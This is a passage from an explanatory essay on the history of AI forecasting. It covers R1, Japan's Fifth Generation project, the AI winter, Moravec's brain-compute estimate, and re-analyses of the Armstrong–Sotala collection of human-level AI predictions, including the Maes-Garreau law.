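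John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program in 1980 with about 750 rules. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff were changing about half of them every year because the company kept introducing new parts, which the program could not learn about by itself. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says R1 was saving DEC about $40 million a year by 1986. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million. Savings on that scale impressed other companies. Du Pont's head of AI told Time that the company had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. According to the same textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

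### The Fifth Generation plan

Japan's government wanted to go much further. In 1979 a committee began two years of work on the computers the country would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC, a non-profit body that promoted the Japanese computer industry, published the committee's plan in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981). Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense integrated circuits. The fifth would have new parts and a new function, which was to reason with stored knowledge.

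The committee chose logic programming as the basis. The programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, from "all cod are fish" and "all fish have gills", it can infer that all cod have gills. The committee counted this as one inference and estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions to make it. Existing machines could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The target was 100 million to 1 billion, at least a thousand times as many.

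The committee also hoped that the new computers would save energy, help to care for an ageing population, and raise productivity in farming and fishing, perhaps enough to make Japan self-sufficient in food. (Japan produced about 53% of its calories in 1980 and 40% in 2000.) National pride was another motive. Shapiro (1992), quoting his own report from ten years earlier, recalls that Japan hoped to refute the accusation that it only exploited knowledge from abroad.

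JIPDEC (1982) printed a discussion from the Tokyo conference where the committee presented its work. In it, C. Read, who directed a research organisation owned by British banks, warned that workers had moved from farms to factories and then to services, and would have nowhere to go if computers took over service jobs.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project in 1982 and set up an institute called ICOT to run it. The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for building the main subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The last stage took a year longer than planned. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

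### What the project built

ICOT's main products were parallel inference machines, which split a logic program among many processors running at once. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, the largest with 512 processors. The bigger machines peaked at more than 100 million inferences a second, which met the low end of the target range.

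The committee had also set targets, some very specific, for what people would do with the computers. It expected the machines to be in wide use in the 1990s, so the table uses the end of 1999 as the deadline. The table counts a success by anyone, not just by ICOT.

| Aim in the 1981 plan | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | ICOT's parallel machines, 1992 | Met on time, at the low end |
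| A database machine holding 100 to 1,000 gigabytes | Ordinary commercial databases of this size, 1990s | Met on time |
| Translation between several languages, 90% accurate, at 30% of the human cost or less | Translation by neural networks from about 2016 | Met late, by about 17 years |
| Answers to questions in a variety of professional fields | Language models by 2023, but the plan set no standard of accuracy | Too vague to score |
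| A typewriter that takes dictation, with 10,000 words | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, 1997 | Met on time |
| Natural spoken conversation | ChatGPT's voice mode, 2024 | Met late, by 25 years |
| Recognising a few hundred people by voice | Laboratory systems using clear recordings, mid-1990s | Met on time |
| 100,000 pictures stored in a form useful for reasoning | Storage was easy by the 1990s, but "useful" is undefined | Too vague to score |
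| Programs written from a description in ordinary language | Language models from about 2021 | Met late, by about 22 years |
| Robots with senses and intelligence close to a person's | None with a person's range of abilities | Not yet met, 27 years after the date |

ICOT met the speed target, which depended on its own machines. The successes in speech and translation came from elsewhere, with programs that learned from large numbers of recorded or written examples. Faster inference did not help translation much, because nobody had managed to write down the rules and facts that a good translator uses.

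ICOT's description of its work had also become more modest. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Fuchi, the institute's research director, said the project offered "basic technologies" for future translation systems. By 1992, ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described the goal as a technology that combined knowledge processing with parallel processing. The project met that goal, which was much easier than the one set in 1981.

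### The reviews of 1992

ICOT invited foreign researchers to judge the results. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) calls the project "an outstanding success". He credits it with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains in speed. But Bibel was hardly a neutral judge, because he had shared the project's vision since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at its first conference.

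Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) is more useful, although Tick had worked at ICOT himself. He says most foreign researchers praised the vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. While ICOT was designing special processors for logic, ordinary microprocessors were getting faster every year, and they could run existing software. ICOT gave away its main programs, but they were written in a language that ran only on its own machines. ICOT needed a follow-on project to move them to ordinary computers.

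Tick also credited the project with a less visible success, training a generation of computer scientists. ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, gave them email and contact with universities, and produced an unusually large number of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation. Several members changed employers, which surprised companies used to lifetime employment. Japan could have had these real benefits for much less than ¥54 billion, and Tick himself recommended a permanent research institute that would not have to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

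### What the optimism was about

Muehlhauser argues that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs rather than human-level AI. The spending supports him, since companies were buying systems to configure computers and diagnose faulty disk drives. His argument also fits the recollection of the writer Daniel Crevier, who thought at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that expert systems were almost within reach. The 1982 *Fortune* article that warned of the first-step fallacy opened by comparing intelligent computers to the Industrial Revolution, but it mostly discussed the difficulties. Two years later the magazine said that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

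The Fifth Generation plan is the best evidence on the other side. JIPDEC's 1982 summary says that the intelligence of the new systems will improve to "approach that of a human being", and the 1981 report makes a similar prediction for robots in the 1990s. The project was one of the most prominent in computing that decade, and the United States and Britain set up programmes partly in response. Yet its numerical targets were far more modest. The minimum for a system that answered questions was 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, which is nowhere near human-level AI. The committee seems to have used the language of human intelligence to describe narrower goals.

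Speakers on Schank's panel, at a 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, gave evidence for both views. Schank described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems. The developer thought these systems already contained everything an expert knew and behaved "just like a person". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that only five years earlier AI researchers had been talking about cloning the human mind. But John McDermott, who had more experience than most of selling the technology, found customers cautious. When they discussed a possible system, he often suggested a grander role for it than they did.

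On balance, Muehlhauser is right about the researchers and the companies, but less so about the public and the Japanese planners. Schank's expectations show how much less optimistic the researchers had become. In about 1974 he thought he could solve his chosen problems within ten years, but by 1984 he said he might not solve them in fifty.

### The "AI winter"

Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote R1) chaired the panel and asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen in the next five years. In his scenario, DARPA's driverless vehicles would fail, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid any connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". Muehlhauser credits the panel with introducing the term, but McDermott's wording suggests that other researchers were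 already using it.

Drew McDermott thought even a mild version unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. An audience member was less confident. He couldn't see any successful expert systems other than R1, and asked for names. John McDermott named several but admitted he didn't know how much money they were saving.

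Something like a mild version of the worst case happened. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed from 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to replace them. DARPA cut its spending on expert systems at about the same time, and many of the start-ups closed over the next few years. But the Fifth Generation project kept its funding to the end, and Japan did not leave the computer industry.

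### Moravec's calculation

The collection Muehlhauser examined contains three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Moravec explained his reasoning in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing the brain does, then worked out when a machine could do as much.

He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from programming robots to see that a computer needed about 100 calculations for each point, so matching the retina would take

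1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second

He then multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain. The factor was a compromise between the ratio of neuron counts, which was smaller, and the ratio of volumes, which was larger. The result was 10¹³, or ten trillion, calculations per second.

The best supercomputers of the time were about a thousand times slower, at 10¹⁰. Moravec had charted the price of computing since the start of the century and found that the power available for a given sum was doubling about every two years. The wait is then

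years = doubling time × log₂(required ÷ available)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. With Moravec's numbers,

years = 2 × log₂(10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰) = 2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 2 × 10 = 20

This gives 2008, and Moravec wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. The personal computer would have to be 10,000 times cheaper, which takes another 13.3 doublings. At two years per doubling, that would take until about 2035, so the 2030 date assumes a doubling every 20 months.

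These forecasts were about hardware. He expected human-level AI to take longer, predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

### How errors move the date

The retina makes up a tiny part of the nervous system, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Moravec raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating the brain's computing power and found a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. But an error in the estimate changes the forecast date surprisingly little.

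| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | Increase needed from 1988 | Wait | Date for a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 100 times | 13 years | 2001 |
| 10¹³ | 1,000 times | 20 years | 2008 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10,000 times | 27 years | 2015 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 times | 33 years | 2021 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000,000 times | 47 years | 2035 |

A tenfold error in the estimate always moves the date by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 years, so Moravec could give a fairly definite date from such a rough estimate. An error in the growth rate matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If the doubling time were three years instead of two, the wait for 10¹³ would be 30 years instead of 20.

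### Computing prices since 1988

Both hardware forecasts came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a supercomputer that ran at just over 10¹³ calculations per second and cost about $5 million. In November 2020 Microsoft began selling the Xbox Series X, a games console that runs at about 1.2 × 10¹³ calculations per second, for $499. A machine costing under $1,000 had therefore reached Moravec's figure ten years ahead of his date.

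The comparison makes his forecast look a little better than it was. The console reaches this speed only when it does many similar calculations at once, and it would be much slower at a program that has to run one step at a time. But the brain also does many things at once, and so do the neural networks used in today's AI.

A higher estimate of the brain's power also cannot explain why human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors can do about 10¹⁷ low-precision calculations a second, which matches the top of Carlsmith's range. In 2023 they cost roughly $3 million, well under the price of Moravec's supercomputer.

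### Hardware and methods

An obvious objection to Moravec's calculation is that a fast computer is no use for this purpose unless someone knows how to program it. Minsky and Schank had already made this point about expert systems in the 1984 *Fortune* article. They thought the programs mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would require breakthroughs in programming. In Austin, Chandrasekaran similarly criticized people who thought that running 30,000 rules would succeed where fewer had failed. The Fifth Generation project is good evidence for the objection, since its engineers got the speed they wanted but still could not build most of the applications.

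Moravec answered that researchers find methods more easily when they have enough computing power to try them out. In a 1998 article he argued that AI programs had stayed at about a million instructions per second from the 1960s to around 1990. Improvements in computers had gone into making them cheaper, so each researcher's program ran no faster.

Events since 2012 largely support him. That year three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in an annual contest in identifying objects in photographs. It got 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the next best entry. The main ideas were old. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a similar layered network in 1980, while working for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, but he could not have run the Toronto experiment in that decade at any price. Researchers had popularised the training method in 1986. The Toronto group had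 far more labelled photographs than earlier researchers, and two $500 graphics cards that together could do about 3 × 10¹² calculations a second, a third of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

Better methods mattered too. Researchers at OpenAI found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computing to learn to recognise images as well as the 2012 network. Language models depend on the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Someone with today's hardware and only the methods of 1988 could not build such a model. The objection is therefore right that hardware is not enough, but wrong if it means that methods improve independently of hardware.

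Moravec's calculation also omits the computing needed for learning. His figure is for running a mind that already exists, and training a neural network takes far more computing than using it once. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A brain running at 10¹³ calculations a second would do about 6 × 10²¹ in its first twenty years, or about a fiftieth as many. Moravec's $10 million supercomputer would have needed about a thousand years to train GPT-3, so a laboratory that had one in 2008 could not have built a modern language model with it, even if it already knew the right method.

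## Are predictions of human-level AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Many people suspect that AI forecasters in every decade name a year about two decades away, and that it makes little difference whether they can show the arithmetic behind their dates, as Moravec could. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

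### A constant horizon or a fixed date

Vinge's second version is easier to check. If *t* is the year of a forecast and *D* is the year it names, the horizon is *D* − *t*. The horizon shrinks by one year each year if a forecaster keeps naming the same *D*. To keep it constant at *c* years, the forecaster has to name *t* + *c* every time, so the predicted year moves one year later each year.

| Year of forecast | Constant horizon of 20 years | Fixed date of 2030 |
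|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1990 | 2030, 60 years ahead |
| 1990 | 2010 | 2030, 40 years ahead |
| 2010 | 2030 | 2030, 20 years ahead |
| 2020 | 2040 | 2030, 10 years ahead |

In 2010 the two forecasters give the same answer. We therefore can't tell from forecasts made around the same time which kind of forecaster made them, however closely the forecasts cluster. To test the saying, we need forecasts from several decades. A forecaster can also fit neither pattern. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good's predicted date moved two years later for every year that passed.

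The saying implies that forecasts cluster a certain number of years ahead and that this number stays the same over the decades. Some evidence supports the first claim, but the second is much harder to check.

### The collection of 95 forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from the database that Armstrong and Sotala used, which contains 257 predictions, 95 of which forecast a date. In a first look at the data, *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) found that the usual version of the saying, 20 to 30 years, didn't quite fit. A range of 15 to 25 years fitted better and included over a third of the forecasts. Leaving out the twelve forecasts of more than 75 years raised the share to 40%. Extending the range to 30 years raised it only to 50%, so rather few forecasts were for 26 to 30 years.

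Armstrong and Sotala split the forecasts into two groups. Of the 62 they labelled expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). In total, 34 of 95 forecasts (36%) fell in that range. If the 83 forecasts within 75 years had been spread evenly, a ten-year range would have held about 11 of them, so the forecasts do cluster there. But nearly two-thirds fall outside the range, so predictions of human-level AI are not always 15 to 25 years away.

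The hump is also less impressive because nobody had named the range beforehand. The paper presents "15 to 25 years" as folklore to test, but Armstrong had settled on that range after seeing that 20 to 30 did not work on the same data. Forecasts of almost anything will cluster somewhere, and one can usually find a range that contains the cluster. A fair test would use forecasts that nobody had looked at yet.

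Armstrong's conversion of each statement into a single year may have added to the hump. Under his midpoint rule, "within forty years" became a horizon of 20 years if he read it as a span and 40 if he read it as a deadline. Any "within" statement of 32 to 50 years would fall in the 16-to-25-year band if he read it as a span. Nobody has published a count of the affected entries.

The early part of the collection is incomplete in another way. Armstrong found no forecast from before the 1990s with a horizon of more than fifty years. He thought this was partly an artefact, because early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to plot. Later sceptics were more inclined to say "in a century or two", so their forecasts could be included. The longer horizons in later forecasts could therefore partly reflect a change in how sceptics expressed themselves.

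### The error about experts

The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical forecasts, was the result of a mistake. It had suggested that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, but did have one for how the person had arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts were labelled "expert authority", the same as the paper's number of experts, and 33 were not. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread the column.

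"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert had offered an opinion without giving reasons or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. The comparison therefore put many people in the wrong group, so it is unsurprising that the two groups looked alike. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were counted as non-experts. Good, Moravec and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others.

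Grace found the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, had posted the spreadsheet in two versions, one of them without his own estimates, and encouraged readers to choose their own dates by rules they had fixed in advance. (He had left in a forecast of his own from 2007, which put AI in 2207 and which he no longer believed.)

After Grace's discovery, Armstrong counted again using four groups. One consisted of researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who work explicitly on machines with broad human abilities. He also widened the band to 10 to 25 years.

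| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except the last still had a clear tendency to choose 10 to 25 years, as far as such sparse data could show. This is a generous reading for the ordinary AI researchers, since almost as many of them predicted that human-level AI was more than 75 years away. The AGI researchers fit the saying best, but there were only 13 of them, so 54% means seven people. They also chose their field partly because they thought the goal was within reach, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general expected.

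The correction does not change the total of 34 forecasts out of 95, because that count doesn't depend on who was an expert. But the argument that researchers' dates must be worthless because amateurs give the same ones no longer holds, since the groups differ a good deal in the recount.

### Failed forecasts compared with the rest

Armstrong and Sotala gave another reason to distrust recent forecasts. Fifteen of the 95 forecasts had already failed, and their time horizons were very similar to those of the whole collection. The researchers inferred that newer forecasts probably had the same errors.

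AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Forecasts with short horizons fail first, so they are overrepresented among the forecasts that have already failed. Suppose nine people made forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000: three for ten years ahead, three for twenty and three for thirty. If nothing they predicted had happened by the end of 2010, the number of failed forecasts at each horizon would be as follows.

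| Horizon | Forecasts made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 | 9 |
| 20 years | 9 | 6 |
| 30 years | 9 | 3 |

Half of these forecasters' failures have a ten-year horizon, compared with a third of all their forecasts, even though the forecasters never changed their habits. For the failures to match the full set, later forecasters would have had to choose shorter horizons than earlier ones. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala noticed therefore suggests, if anything, that old and new forecasts differ, but it is weak evidence either way because there are only fifteen failures.

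### AI Impacts' re-analysis

Comparing old forecasts directly with new ones avoids this problem. AI Impacts first cleaned up the collection, removing summaries of large surveys, duplicates, repeated forecasts by one person less than ten years apart, and statements that weren't about general AI. It also added some forecasts that the original search had missed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 forecasts that remained. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute, which had paid for the original search.)

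AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with the year by which each statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. This treats "in about a hundred years" and "within about a hundred years" alike, whereas a midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart. One weakness is that someone who says AI will obviously exist before 3000 is counted as predicting the year 3000. The median date under the new rule was 2037, seven years later than under Armstrong's.

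The correlation between the year of a forecast and its horizon was 0.13. A correlation of 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship, and −1 would mean that horizons shrank at a constant rate over time. For 65 pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation of about 0.12, positive or negative, is typical, so 0.13 is compatible with a constant horizon.

It is not strong evidence for one, because forecasters who held to a fixed date would not have produced a figure near −1 either. Suppose that they aimed at dates scattered around 2040 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 years, and made their forecasts evenly over two decades, which gives the forecast years a standard deviation of about 5.8. The expected correlation would be

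−5.8 ÷ √(5.8² + 30²) ≈ −0.19

The test therefore has to distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of about −0.2, using 65 forecasts, some of them extreme. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace 2015) mentions a forecast made in 2012 for the year 3012. If AI Impacts kept it in the calculation, that thousand-year horizon alone could have raised the correlation noticeably. The result slightly favours a constant horizon, but AI Impacts warns that it is weak evidence about long-run trends, since most of the forecasts come from the last decade or two of the collection.

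Splitting the forecasts at the year 2000 has the same limitation. Many of the earlier forecasts came from the 1990s, so the comparison is largely between forecasts made close together in time. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

Forecasts from before 1980 do look different. There are six in this version of the collection, and all six have horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side, the probability of this would be

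(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

The calculation assumes that the six were independent, which is doubtful because the first AI researchers knew each other and read each other's papers. Still, the early public forecasts were probably more optimistic than later ones, which is evidence against the claim that the predicted wait stays constant. The 1972 survey is evidence against this early optimism, since its median answer was a wait of fifty years.

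The medians for separate groups are more revealing than the overall correlation.

| Group | Median date, forecasts before 2000 | Median date, forecasts since 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 | 63 years later |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 | 1 year earlier |
| Everyone else | 2036 | 2101 | 65 years later |
| All, including AGI researchers | 2024 | 2042 | 18 years later |

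The futurists made predictions as if human-level AI had a fixed arrival date. The AI researchers' median date moved 63 years later. That is slightly more than the time between Turing's 1950 paper and the end of the original search in 2012, so they must have come to predict a longer wait. Neither group's predictions stayed a constant number of years away, and early and late forecasts look similar partly because the two groups are averaged together. These medians come from very few people (seven early AI researchers and 16 later ones, eight early futurists and six later ones), and AI Impacts calls the early figures noisy. They are still a good reason not to treat AI forecasters as if they all predicted in the same way.

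The data give almost no support to a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law. If it were true, older forecasters would choose shorter horizons, because they have less time left to live. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and in AI Impacts' version of the data the correlation between age and horizon was −0.017.

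### Surveys and public statements

People who answer a survey tend to give later dates than people who volunteer a forecast. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. It could calculate a single difference for four of them. Three had medians 23, 11 and 7 years later than the statements, and one had a median 2 years earlier, which averages to about ten years later. The other three surveys fell within the range of the statements. The groups are only roughly matched, and one set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people with exciting news are keener to publish.

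Typical survey answers fall outside the 15-to-25-year range. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which they gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, with 2012 as the earliest year they could choose. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the later posting of their results, gives median answers for a 50% chance that run from 2040, among people at AGI conferences, to 2050, which is 28 to 38 years after 2012. The AGI group's medians for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2022 and 2065, so "about thirty years" was the middle of a very wide range, which a saying about twenty or thirty years leaves out.

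Respondents may also have had different machines in mind, so two people who gave the same date may not have been making the same forecast. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives an example from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in the risks of AI, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Asked about machines roughly as good as humans, the AI researcher Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, chose instead to forecast when AI could do about 80% of human jobs.

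### Where the forecasts came from

Muehlhauser objects that the 65 forecasts come from too narrow a group of people to support any strong conclusion. Five are by the first AI scientists. Another 18 are by a close-knit circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists about the future of technology. A further 23 come from Kruel's interviews. That makes 46 of 65, or 71%. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remaining category, but the total of 65 leaves room for only 19.)

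The three groups weaken the test in different ways. The futurists had discussed the subject with each other for years, so their 18 estimates were not independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including a leading mathematician and a historian, but he questioned them all within about two years, so their answers can't show whether horizons changed over time. The first AI scientists are the only sizeable group from before the 1990s, but the group has just five people.

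The searchers' connections may also have affected which forecasts they found. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the search, thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he came across several that the collection lacks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites AI Impacts' count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those in surveys. The 65 are about 5% of that number.

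The most serious gap in the collection is between 1971 and 1992, where it has only three individual forecasts to connect the first optimists to the futurists of the 1990s. If forecasters had always said AI was about twenty years away, people in 1980 would have expected it in about 2000, but we can't tell from three extrapolations of computing power whether they did. Most researchers gave no forecast in those years, which also fits poorly with the claim that forecasters always say twenty years.

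### A common answer, but not a law

About twenty years is a common answer in public statements about human-level AI, and probably the most common one. AI Impacts similarly found weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in around 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes this. Forecasts of about 20 years aren't unique to AI, since that was the median forecast of RAND's experts in 1964 for both automation and space. But no version of the range covers much more than half of the forecasts, and AI researchers as a group have not kept to it. The collection also has too few forecasts to show that anyone kept to it for half a century.

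Someone who hears "twenty years" today therefore can't dismiss it just because others have said it before. The same number can come from habit or from a real change of mind, and the forecaster's earlier answers are often the best way to tell. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which was 24 years away and just inside the 15-to-25-year range. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that this date was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The horizon therefore fell from 38 years to 24 in one year, a drop that neither a constant horizon nor a fixed date would have produced.

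## Why a predicted date can keep moving back

When human-level AI fails to arrive by a predicted year, someone usually names a later one. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good moved his own predicted date 16 years later. Critics tend to blame forecasters' motives, such as the hope of living to see the machine or the wish not to be proved wrong. More mundane explanations include which forecasters get quoted and how little anyone can learn from a machine that doesn't exist yet. In some circumstances, a sensible forecaster should keep moving the date later.

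### Hoping to live long enough

The lifespan theory goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and so escape death. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, recalled that the years matched in every case. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) adds that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

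Kelly named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. Kelly's wording was looser than Maes's finding. He said only that most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits that description, even if they never considered when they might die. Yet when Kelly gathered predictions of superhuman AI, only about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

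The stricter version, that people predict AI for around the time they expect to die, is easier to test. If it were true, a 40-year-old would say about forty years and a 70-year-old about fifteen, so the correlation between age and the number of years predicted would be close to −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017. A few extreme forecasts can hide a pattern in a correlation, but they have little effect on a count. Armstrong and Sotala found that 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is only slightly more than the nine or so expected by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it.

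Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind could save its owner fairly directly, while human-level AI would not, so wishful thinking might affect forecasts of mind copying but not of human-level AI. Her result could also be a coincidence. A 45-year-old who says "25 years" is naming the year they turn 70, so middle-aged researchers who all gave the usual answer would have produced much the same match.

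People can also mention their own deaths in a forecast without wishful thinking. Computational Complexity (2022), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that a mathematician who was asked when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved answered, "In your lifetime but not in mine." The questioner, who was about ten years younger, found this suspiciously precise. The answer is the opposite of what the law predicts, because the mathematician expected to die before the proof.

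### Too far away to check

The other motive critics suggest is self-protection. As Armstrong and Sotala describe it, a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career.

Forecasters are unlikely to admit that they choose distant dates to avoid being caught out, but if they do, it should show in their predictions. Those with many working years left would need longer horizons to be safe. A 35-year-old who says "twenty years" will be only 55 when the date arrives, while a 60-year-old could safely say "ten". Age and horizon would again be strongly related, but they aren't. Forecasters should also avoid near dates more in public than in anonymous surveys, where a mistake can't embarrass them. Yet public statements give dates about ten years earlier than surveys do. This is evidence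 against the fear of being caught out, but not against self-interest in general, because forecasters who want to seem relevant would give earlier dates in public.

The best evidence would be a forecaster who named one date in public but relied on another in private letters, bets or financial plans. Nobody seems to have collected such cases. Some forecasters clearly did risk being proved wrong, however. At 41, Herbert Simon said his predictions would come true within ten years. They failed in the middle of his career, but he later won computing's Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, so the penalty for a failed forecast can't have been severe.

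In January 2018, Brooks posted a list of dated predictions on his blog so that people could hold him to them. He stopped at 2050 because he would then be 95 and probably too exhausted to argue about the results. On a chart of forecasters' ages and predicted dates, he could look like an example of the Maes-Garreau law, but he chose his cutoff based on how long he could defend his predictions.

### Who gets quoted

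The date can appear to move back even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers each stick to a different predicted year for human-level AI, one to 1980, one to 1990, and so on up to 2070. Journalists ignore dates less than ten years away as absurd and dates more than thirty years away as dull.

| Year | Dates that journalists quote | Middle date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1980, 1990, 2000 | 1990 | 20 years |
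| 1990 | 2000, 2010, 2020 | 2010 | 20 years |
| 2010 | 2020, 2030, 2040 | 2030 | 20 years |

Someone who read the news throughout those forty years would conclude that AI is always twenty years away. To detect this effect, we would have to follow the same forecasters over time, but few of them have given more than one date for human-level AI.

Some selection certainly happens. In forecasts made since 2000, researchers in artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2033, 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts guesses that the tendency of optimists to become experts makes median dates around two decades earlier, and that the tendency to publish and record exciting forecasts makes them less than one decade earlier. Biases like these would make forecasts too early in every decade, so the predicted dates would keep passing and new optimists would predict later ones.

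### Feedback, steady work and insight

Psychologists have found that experts judge best when their tasks repeat, can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out the next day whether it rained. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of such conditions and found only one clearly in its favour, which was that people expect some errors. Forecasters can create feedback by also predicting smaller steps along the way, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many had not tried this.

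A lack of feedback explains why predicted dates are so scattered but not why they move later, since guesses made without feedback could just as easily be too late as too early.

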